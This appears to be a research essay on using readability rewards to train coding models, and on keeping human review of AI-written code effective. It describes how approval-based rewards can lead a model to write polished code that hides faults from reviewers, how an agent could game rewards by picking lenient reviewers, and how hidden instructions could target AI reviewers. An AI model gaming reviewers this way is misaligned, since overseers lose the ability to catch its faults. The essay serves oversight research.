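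One of the blockers was a problem that a reviewer can spot but a test can't. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through a new helper function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. The program printed the right text, but if somebody later changed where the helper sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place.

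Written criteria like these would make a better reward than raw merge decisions, because developers can reward clarity separately from other qualities. But they take a lot of work. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task.

Review comments are easier to collect, since reviewers write them anyway and often explain what they want changed. Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, rewarded a model for writing comments similar to those of human reviewers. That trains a model to review code rather than write it, but developers could use the same kind of data to find changes that reviewers requested for clarity, then reward a model for producing the revised code.

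### Combining reviewers who disagree

Reviewers of the same change often disagree. In *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues (2021) analysed 49,694 reviews from the OpenStack and Qt open-source communities. Between 15% and 37% of the patch revisions they studied received both positive and negative scores. In one case, one reviewer approved a patch and another blocked it, thinking it should cover more. They argued for five days without agreeing. A month later the author abandoned the patch and never submitted another to that project.

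A reward has to turn such disagreements into one number. Suppose two groups of reviewers score two versions of the same code from 1 to 5:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (60% of reviewers) | 5 | 3 |
| Group B (40% of reviewers) | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Lower of the two group scores | 2 | 3 |

This is a reversal, because each group prefers a different version. Version 1 has the higher average, at 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8, compared with 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4 for version 2. A model trained on the average would learn to write version 1 for everyone. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) makes the same point about language models in general: a single reward fitted to a mixed group reflects the majority's preferences and can miss the minority's.

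The alternative in that paper's title is to maximise the minimum, which means choosing the version whose lowest group score is highest. Here that is version 2, because its lower score is 3 and version 1's is 2. This could be sensible if group B would miss serious faults in version 1. But the result also depends on how people use the scale. Suppose group A becomes stricter and scores both versions two points lower, at 3 and 1. Nobody's preference has changed, and the average still favours version 1 by 0.4, but the rule now selects version 1 because its lower score is 2 and version 2's is 1.

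Developers could also base the reward on the judgement of whoever reviews the change. Version 1 would then earn 5 from a reviewer in group A and 2 from one in group B. If the model doesn't know who the reviewer will be, this is just a noisier way of rewarding the average. Hirao and colleagues explain that some projects assign reviewers automatically, while others let the author invite them. An agent that can invite reviewers could easily exploit the reward by choosing lenient ones.

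If the model knows the reviewer's group, it can write version 1 for group A and version 2 for group B. This raises the average review score from 3.8 to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6. But the code stays in the project after review. If later readers come from the same mix of groups, they give version 1 an average of 3.8 and version 2 an average of 3.4, so all the code together averages 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.4 × 3.4 = 3.64. It would have averaged 3.8 if the model had always written version 1.

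Each review therefore gains 0.8, and each later reading loses 0.16. In this example, matching the reviewer does more harm than good once people read the code more than five times after the review. This doesn't include the added harm of having two styles in one project.

### Can a language model stand in for the reviewer?

Reinforcement learning scores far more programs than people could review, so a language model would probably have to imitate the reviewers. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested 13 such judges on choices that developers had made while working. In each case, a developer had seen two AI-written answers and picked one. There were about 500 pairs for each of three kinds of task:

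| Task | Best judge matched the developer | Other people matched the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Completing code | 68% | 83% |
| Editing code on request | 56% | 67% |
| Answering in a chat | 67% | 70% |

Guessing would match the developer's choice 50% of the time. The judges' figures leave out pairs where a judge changed its answer when the two options were swapped, which many judges often did. The human figures show how often the majority choice of several people matched the developer's. They come from only 30 pairs per task, so each could easily be off by 15 points. Still, they suggest that people often disagree with the developer too, and that even a judge that perfectly imitated a typical engineer would be wrong about many individual choices.

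Mittal and colleagues also examined why the judges made mistakes. They had a language model mark which answer in each pair was better on criteria such as clarity and error handling, then estimated how much weight the developers and the judges gave each criterion. For code completions and edits, the judges gave clarity too little weight. In chats, they gave too much weight to explanations and too little to details specific to the developer's problem.

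In one example, a developer had two ways to start a calculation on stock prices. The developer picked the version that set the first day's answer explicitly, but five of the eight judges that gave consistent answers preferred the one that left it implicit. Mittal and colleagues suggest that clarity may depend on things the judges couldn't see, such as the team's conventions. If so, showing a judge more of the repository might help.

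Xie and colleagues let Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.4, inspect the Mathlib repository before judging whether a change was ready to merge, but its verdicts still often differed from the maintainers' decisions. It correctly classified 92% of the versions that maintainers had accepted but only 12% of those they hadn't. A reward based on these verdicts would give most patches the same score. Codex's numerical scores were slightly more informative, ranking a random accepted version above a random unaccepted one 61% of the time.

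The models in both studies are no longer the best available, and newer ones may do better. But these tests were easier than imitating a particular reviewer, because a judge only had to predict a choice, whichever developer or maintainer made it. Telling models to play a certain kind of reader didn't reliably help in Rong and colleagues' experiments. Developers should therefore check a judge against the reviewer's decisions before training on its scores, as they would with automatic checks for norms.

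### Few decisions and departing reviewers

One person rarely supplies enough decisions to train a reward model. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) write that this usually takes thousands of examples per person. Half the projects that Zhang and colleagues studied had 106 or fewer closed pull requests in total. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), each change to an open-source project has one or two reviewers on average, so few people judge the same code.

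The usual reply is to pool people who have similar tastes. Shenfeld and colleagues write each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared parts:

r(reader, code) = λ₁φ₁(code) + λ₂φ₂(code) + …

Each φ is a scoring function learned from everyone's choices, and each λ is the weight this reader gives it. One φ might roughly track brevity and another the amount of explanation. The system needs only 10 to 20 comparisons from a new reviewer to estimate their λs, if it picks informative ones. When a reviewer leaves, developers can keep the φs and estimate new λs for the replacement.

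In a test, real users preferred the personalised answers over GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. But the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the personal weights, because the shared parts could have improved the answers for everyone.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. They tested the weights on choices between chat answers by 200 people, who had made a median of 225 choices each. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the shared part alone beat the original reward model by about 3 points. When they fitted personal weights to new people from five choices each, accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

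The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. Eldagla and colleagues created artificial users who disagreed on 37% of the pairs. Personal weights predicted those users' choices 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a single shared reward. The real users may have had weaker preferences, or ones that this method couldn't represent.

None of this evidence is about code, and a dislike of dense one-line expressions might be easier to detect than a taste in conversation. But the evidence fits with Vitale and colleagues' failure to personalise readability scores from three examples. It also suggests testing any reward built for particular reviewers by removing the personal part and seeing whether the predictions get worse.

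### Code that wins approval

A model trained on approval learns to write whatever gets approved, even if the reviewer has misunderstood it. Suppose a reviewer catches a certain fault 80% of the time in plain code and 40% of the time in polished code that looks familiar. The reviewer then approves the faulty plain version 20% of the time and the faulty polished version 60% of the time. The polished version's average reward is three times as high, so training pushes the model towards code in which the reviewer misses faults.

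The reviewer may sincerely find the polished version clearer. In Scalabrino and colleagues' tests, readers who claimed to understand a method often couldn't answer questions about it. So asking reviewers to rate clarity separately from correctness would not remove the problem. Developers would need to plant faults in some of the code and check that reviewers still find them as the model's style changes.

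Cognition uses a similar precaution for its written criteria. The author of each task plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with bad code, then fixes any criterion that the bad code wrongly passes. This works before training begins, but a model in training may find tricks the author didn't think of.

Reviewers' standards can also change in response to the model. METR notes that open-source projects may change what they accept as agents write and review more of the code. Approval could then rise simply because reviewers have become familiar with the model's style, just as a style's score could rise because the style is common.

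### Stating preferences when the model is used

Reviewers can also tell a model what they want when they use it, so the model doesn't have to learn one person's taste in training. To train this ability, developers would put a preference in each training task, such as "use few comments" or "prefer plain loops", and reward the model for following it. Because the preference would vary from task to task, the model would learn to follow such requests in general. A reviewer could then keep their preferences in a short file, which a successor could quickly replace.

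Examples of code that the reviewer likes could go in the same file. *PersRM-R1* (2025) found that reward models judged a person's preferences more accurately when given more of that person's examples. Shenfeld and colleagues' method also works at this stage because it steers the model's answers without changing its weights.

Readers can be wrong about which code helps them. Many of the novices in da Costa and colleagues' survey preferred code with extracted methods, although extraction had slowed other novices down on simple tasks. A reviewer's request also affects everyone who reads the code later, so the project's conventions should normally take priority in the code itself.

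The reviewer's preferences can have more influence over the description of the change than over the code. A reviewer who finds the compact version of the order total hard to follow could ask for a step-by-step explanation in the pull request instead of five lines of comments that every later reader has to scroll past.

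## What does this mean for people who must check AI-written code?

The reviewer who approves a change is rarely the last person who has to understand it. Someone may need to check the code again when it breaks, or when a regulator asks what it does. Four kinds of reader matter for oversight, and they start with different knowledge:

| Reader | What they already know | What they need to find out |
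|---|---|---|
| Current maintainer | the project, its helpers and its history | whether the change is safe to merge |
| Successor | the language, but little about the project | how to alter the code without breaking it |
| Domain specialist | the subject, such as accounting, but perhaps little programming | whether the code applies the right rules |
| Outside auditor | other projects, but not this one or its people | whether the code does what its owners say it does |

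### One change, four readers

Suppose an agent adds a revenue figure to a shop's monthly accounts. The shop records a refund as a paid order with a negative amount, and the project's `sum_where` helper again ignores negative amounts. The agent writes:

```python
revenue = sum_where(orders, "amount", paid=True)
```

For orders of 100, 50 and −20, the result is 150. It should be 130.

A maintainer who remembers how `sum_where` treats negatives can spot the fault in a few seconds. A successor doesn't know this, and the name suggests that the function adds up everything that matches. An accountant knows that refunds should reduce revenue but can't tell from this line whether they do. The auditor doesn't know how the helper treats negatives either, has no colleagues to ask, and may not have the helper's file.

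The agent could have written the same fault as a plain loop:

```python
revenue = 0
for order in orders:
    if order.paid and order.amount > 0:
        revenue += order.amount
```

The condition `order.amount > 0` is now visible, so an accountant who can read a little code might ask why refunds are missing. The maintainer must read four lines instead of one, which hardly matters for a single change but adds up over hundreds.

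The better version for an auditor depends on how much of the project they will read. Suppose it takes 60 seconds to find and check the helper and 5 seconds to read each use of it, while each loop takes 15 seconds. For one change, the helper takes 65 seconds and the loop 15. They take the same time at six uses (60 + 6 × 5 = 6 × 15), and after that the helper is faster. The helper also needs checking only once, whereas any of 50 loops could contain its own mistake. So private idioms are hardest for an auditor who samples one or two changes from each of many projects.

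A better name sometimes removes most of the conflict. If the project called its helper `sum_positive_where`, the maintainer would read it just as quickly, and the other three could tell from the name that it sums only positive values. Even if AI tools make naming styles more alike, outsiders will still need names that show what a helper does.

### How much AI-written code do people still review?

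Manual review still seems to be the norm, though reviewers often don't understand every detail of the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

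Public records show much less human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and the paper's figures imply that a person reviewed only about 16%. The type of project seems to explain much of this low rate. In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, people reviewed about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the human-written ones. Some people may also have read the code without leaving a comment. Of the comments people did leave on the agents' pull requests, 26% were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 1.6% on the human-written ones.

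The trend is also hard to interpret. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent, and the comparable figure for human ones was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise.

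*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that after firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A French news report, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, puts the increase in review time at 49%.

### What happens to understanding when an agent writes the code?

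In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web version of a tic-tac-toe variant on a five-by-five board. The researchers randomly gave each student one of two AI tools, both using GPT-4.1, now an old model. One was an agent that edited the student's code directly. The other was a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

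The students had 50 minutes and didn't know a test would follow. They then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets that the questions included. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help.

Students with the agent finished the game faster and met more of its requirements, but they understood their code less well:

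| What the questions tested | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting names that appear in the code | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Recognising their own code | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Stating what a piece of code is for | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Predicting the effect of a change | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The researchers tested recognition by showing each student two pieces of code that did the same thing and asking which one was in the student's program. Students with the agent scored only slightly above 0.50, the score expected from guessing.

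That result is less relevant to oversight, because a reviewer normally has the code on the screen and doesn't need to remember it. The question about purpose is more relevant, and the agent group did clearly worse on it. The questions about predicting the effect of a change are more relevant still, but the groups did almost equally well on them. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that students with an agent still learn how the program behaves.

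The two groups did about equally well when they added features. In the study's statistical model, using the agent raised students' scores by about 0.18 on a 0-to-1 scale because they started from better code, and lowered them by about 0.20 because they understood the code less well. Someone who takes over an AI-written project could face the same trade-off, with working code to build on but nobody who can explain it.

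### Clear code still needs a careful reader

Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 0.78 on the questions, compared with 0.62 for those who accepted edits automatically by sending another prompt. But there were only seven students in the first group, and they had also scored higher on a background quiz, so close reading may not explain the whole difference. Their average was also below the chatbot group's, which was about 0.84.

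Some students said that comments and well-named functions made the agent's code easier to extend. One said the comments showed where to put new features, but that the code as a whole was much harder to understand because they hadn't fully reviewed it. Readable code can therefore help people find where to make changes even when they don't understand the whole program.

If someone who skims a change always misses the fault, then

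chance of catching a fault = chance of reading closely × chance of spotting it when reading closely

Clearer code can lead reviewers to catch fewer faults if its tidy look makes them read fewer changes closely. Suppose reviewers read 80% of changes closely and spot half the faults in those. They catch 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of all faults. If clearer code helps them spot 70% of the faults in the changes they read closely, but they read only half the changes that way, they catch 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%.

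Many programmers believe that something like this is happening. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to help analyse 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and built a theory of how agents affect review. According to the theory, polished code makes reviewers less wary, so they read less closely and catch fewer faults. The team then knows less about its own code, which makes the next review harder. The theory is based on what practitioners think, so it still needs testing. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that fits with it, which found that developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when their priority is to finish a task.

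A readability reward can therefore improve only one of the two numbers, and may make the other worse. Teams can help reviewers read closely in other ways, such as keeping changes small. In the survey Kerner describes, 67% of respondents said pull requests had grown since they adopted AI tools.

### Rewarding what readers can do

Rewarding a model for how clear its code seems is a weak choice for oversight, because the model can increase the reward by making faulty code look trustworthy. The reward can instead depend on whether readers find a planted fault. The correct answer is then known, so a reader who misses the fault lowers the reward, even if they feel confident.

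Readers' impressions have some value. Although people often overestimate how well they understand unfamiliar code, the students' ratings of their own understanding accounted for about a third of the variation in their test scores. But those students had just spent up to 50 minutes working with the code, and nobody had trained the agent to make them feel that they understood it. Training on such ratings could easily weaken the link between the ratings and actual understanding.

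Each kind of reader needs a different test:

| Reader | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Current maintainer | decide whether to merge a change that may contain a planted fault |
| Successor | make a small change without AI help |
| Domain specialist | predict the program's result for a realistic case |
| Outside auditor | trace a reported figure back to the code that produces it |

In the refund example, an accountant could try to predict the revenue the code will calculate from orders of 100, 50 and −20. An answer of 130 would show that the code had misled the accountant, even if they found it perfectly clear.

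Fault-finding tests also need to include sound changes, because otherwise a reader who rejects everything would seem to find every fault. A simple score is the share of faulty changes a reader rejects minus the share of sound changes they reject. A reader who rejects 70% of faulty changes and 20% of sound ones scores 0.5, while one who rejects everything scores 0.

These tests have weaknesses too. Planted faults may be simpler than the ones a capable model leaves behind, and a model could learn a style that makes only planted faults stand out. Developers could reduce this risk by using real past bugs and changing them regularly. People will also read more closely than usual when they know they are looking for faults. To measure everyday reviewing, a project could put faulty changes in the normal queue, as long as its maintainers agree in advance and the system prevents anyone from merging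 them.

### What would such tests cost?

Suppose readers find 50% of planted faults in a model's current style, and developers want to know whether a new style raises that to 65%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of readings needed for each style is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.65, the formula gives 166 readings per style, or 332 in all. At 10 minutes each, they would take about 55 hours and cost about $5,500 at $100 an hour. Separate results for all four kinds of reader would take about 220 hours, and accountants and auditors may charge much more than $100 an hour. The formula also assumes that readings are independent, so the study may need more readings if each person reads several programs.

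Testing how well people find faults in code is affordable as an occasional check, but not as the training reward. If a training run produced 100,000 programs and one person spent 10 minutes on each, this would take almost 17,000 hours and cost about $1.7 million. Developers could instead train on a cheap automatic score and occasionally test whether readers can still find faults. If the score kept rising while readers found fewer of the faults, developers would know to stop using the score.

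The study by Balepur and colleagues took each of the 54 students about two hours, or 108 hours in total. Writing questions for each student's program by hand would have added a lot of work, so the researchers had GPT-5.2 fill in templates and generate wrong answers. They checked the questions about names and snippets and found that 94% to 100% of each type were valid. Two students who answered a sample of questions without seeing the code scored 38%, so the wording didn't give the answers away.

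### One stored version, several views

A project could also avoid choosing between its readers by storing one plain version of the code and having a tool produce a different view for each person. The maintainer might see a compact version, the auditor each helper's code in place of its name, and the accountant an explanation in ordinary language. Reader-specific scores would then apply to the views, which are easy to replace when a reader leaves.

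There is little evidence on how well this works. The closest study is *From Generic to Personalized* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which tested explanations in code review comments. It used two personas, or imaginary users. "Abi" is cautious with unfamiliar technology and likes step-by-step guidance, while "Tim" is confident with it and likes to experiment. A questionnaire matched each of 16 participants to one persona. The participants then read three short pieces of code, each with the original review comment and two versions by GPT-5.2, one for each persona.

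On the three pieces of code, the Abi group chose the comment written for them 50%, 63% and 50% of the time, and the Tim group chose theirs 50%, 50% and 38% of the time. Random choices would have matched a third of the time, but each group had only eight people, so the results are weak evidence that people want different explanations. Both groups valued practical suggestions and warnings about risk more than brevity, so one fairly detailed comment might have suited nearly everybody. The study measured preferences but did not measure understanding.

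Most participants liked the idea of a tool that adapts its comments, but some worried that the feedback would be oversimplified and weren't sure they could trust how the tool adapted it. For oversight, trust is the main problem, because a person who reads only an adapted explanation is checking the explanation rather than the code. If the explanation written for the accountant says that the program "adds up all paid orders", the accountant will probably assume that it includes refunds and approve it. If the same model wrote the code and the explanation, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

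Descriptions of agents' changes don't always match the code. Duma and colleagues cite research that found that agents' pull requests with mismatched descriptions were less likely to be accepted and took longer to merge. Reviewers may have noticed some of the mismatches, but someone who never looks at the code can't notice them.

A view of the code is easier to trust when a conventional program produces it. Such a program can replace `sum_where` with the helper's code by fixed rules, and developers can test it once and reuse it. An explanation in ordinary language has no such guarantee, so readers need a way to check it against the code. The accountant could predict a result from the explanation and then run the stored code on the same orders. If the prediction was 130 and the result was 150, the accountant would know there was a problem without reading any code. This check works only if someone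 thinks to include a refund in the orders, so the stored code still has to be plain enough for an auditor to read directly.

### Should people stop reviewing most code?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should take over almost all human code review. According to Monperrus, agents can already do everything review is for: finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of changes. Human review also takes up 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, and changes often wait more than a day for it.

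Monperrus thinks having agents write code while people must review it is a dead end. The code looks right and passes its tests, so tired reviewers approve it without checking it carefully, and the review queue grows as the agents get faster. Monperrus would instead have independent agents review most changes, and have people handle high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible.

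Monperrus also considers the objection that one AI reviewer might miss a fault, and replies that a project can require several different models to agree and can train them to admit uncertainty. Another objection is that nobody would check how the whole system fits together. Monperrus answers that design documents and separate architecture reviews can do that better than line-by-line inspection, but accepts that there is no complete defence against an attacker who hides instructions to the AI reviewer in the code.

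The data on agents' reviews so far is less encouraging, though hard to interpret. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of agents' pull requests when only AI tools reviewed them and 68.4% when only people did. Much of the AI feedback was noise. The comparison doesn't show who catches more faults, because people may choose to review the more promising changes, and a strict reviewer would also lower the merge rate. Newer models probably do better.

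A stronger reply is that people learn from reviewing. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that people were trying to understand the code in 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% of their comments on agents' code. AI reviewers mostly commented on improvements and defects. Monperrus proposes that agents write explanations for the team, and recommends pair programming and mentoring to replace the conversations lost when people stop reviewing. But an explanation spreads knowledge only if somebody reads it. And in the experiment with students, even those who reviewed the agent's edits file by file understood less than the group that wrote its own code.

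Responsibility is another reason to keep people involved. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, would leave routine proof to tests and use review to judge risk, intent and accountability. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, and 74% of those 118 required human involvement. In the survey that Kerner describes, respondents considered a code change that one agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges. 48% would hold the person who requested the change accountable, although that person may never have read the code.

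Sending only risky changes to people seems a sensible compromise only if those changes can be recognised. In the same survey, 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer attention. The revenue change is one line long, calls a familiar helper and passes its tests. An automated system could easily classify it as routine, even though it puts a wrong figure in the accounts.

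If agents take over routine review, human reviewers will read fewer but riskier changes, and they will know the project less well. A maintainer who hasn't read the last 500 changes is much like a successor, and may not remember that `sum_where` ignores refunds. Code that relies on private knowledge would then be hard to understand even for the project's own maintainers, so a reward for readability should give more weight to readers who are new to the code.
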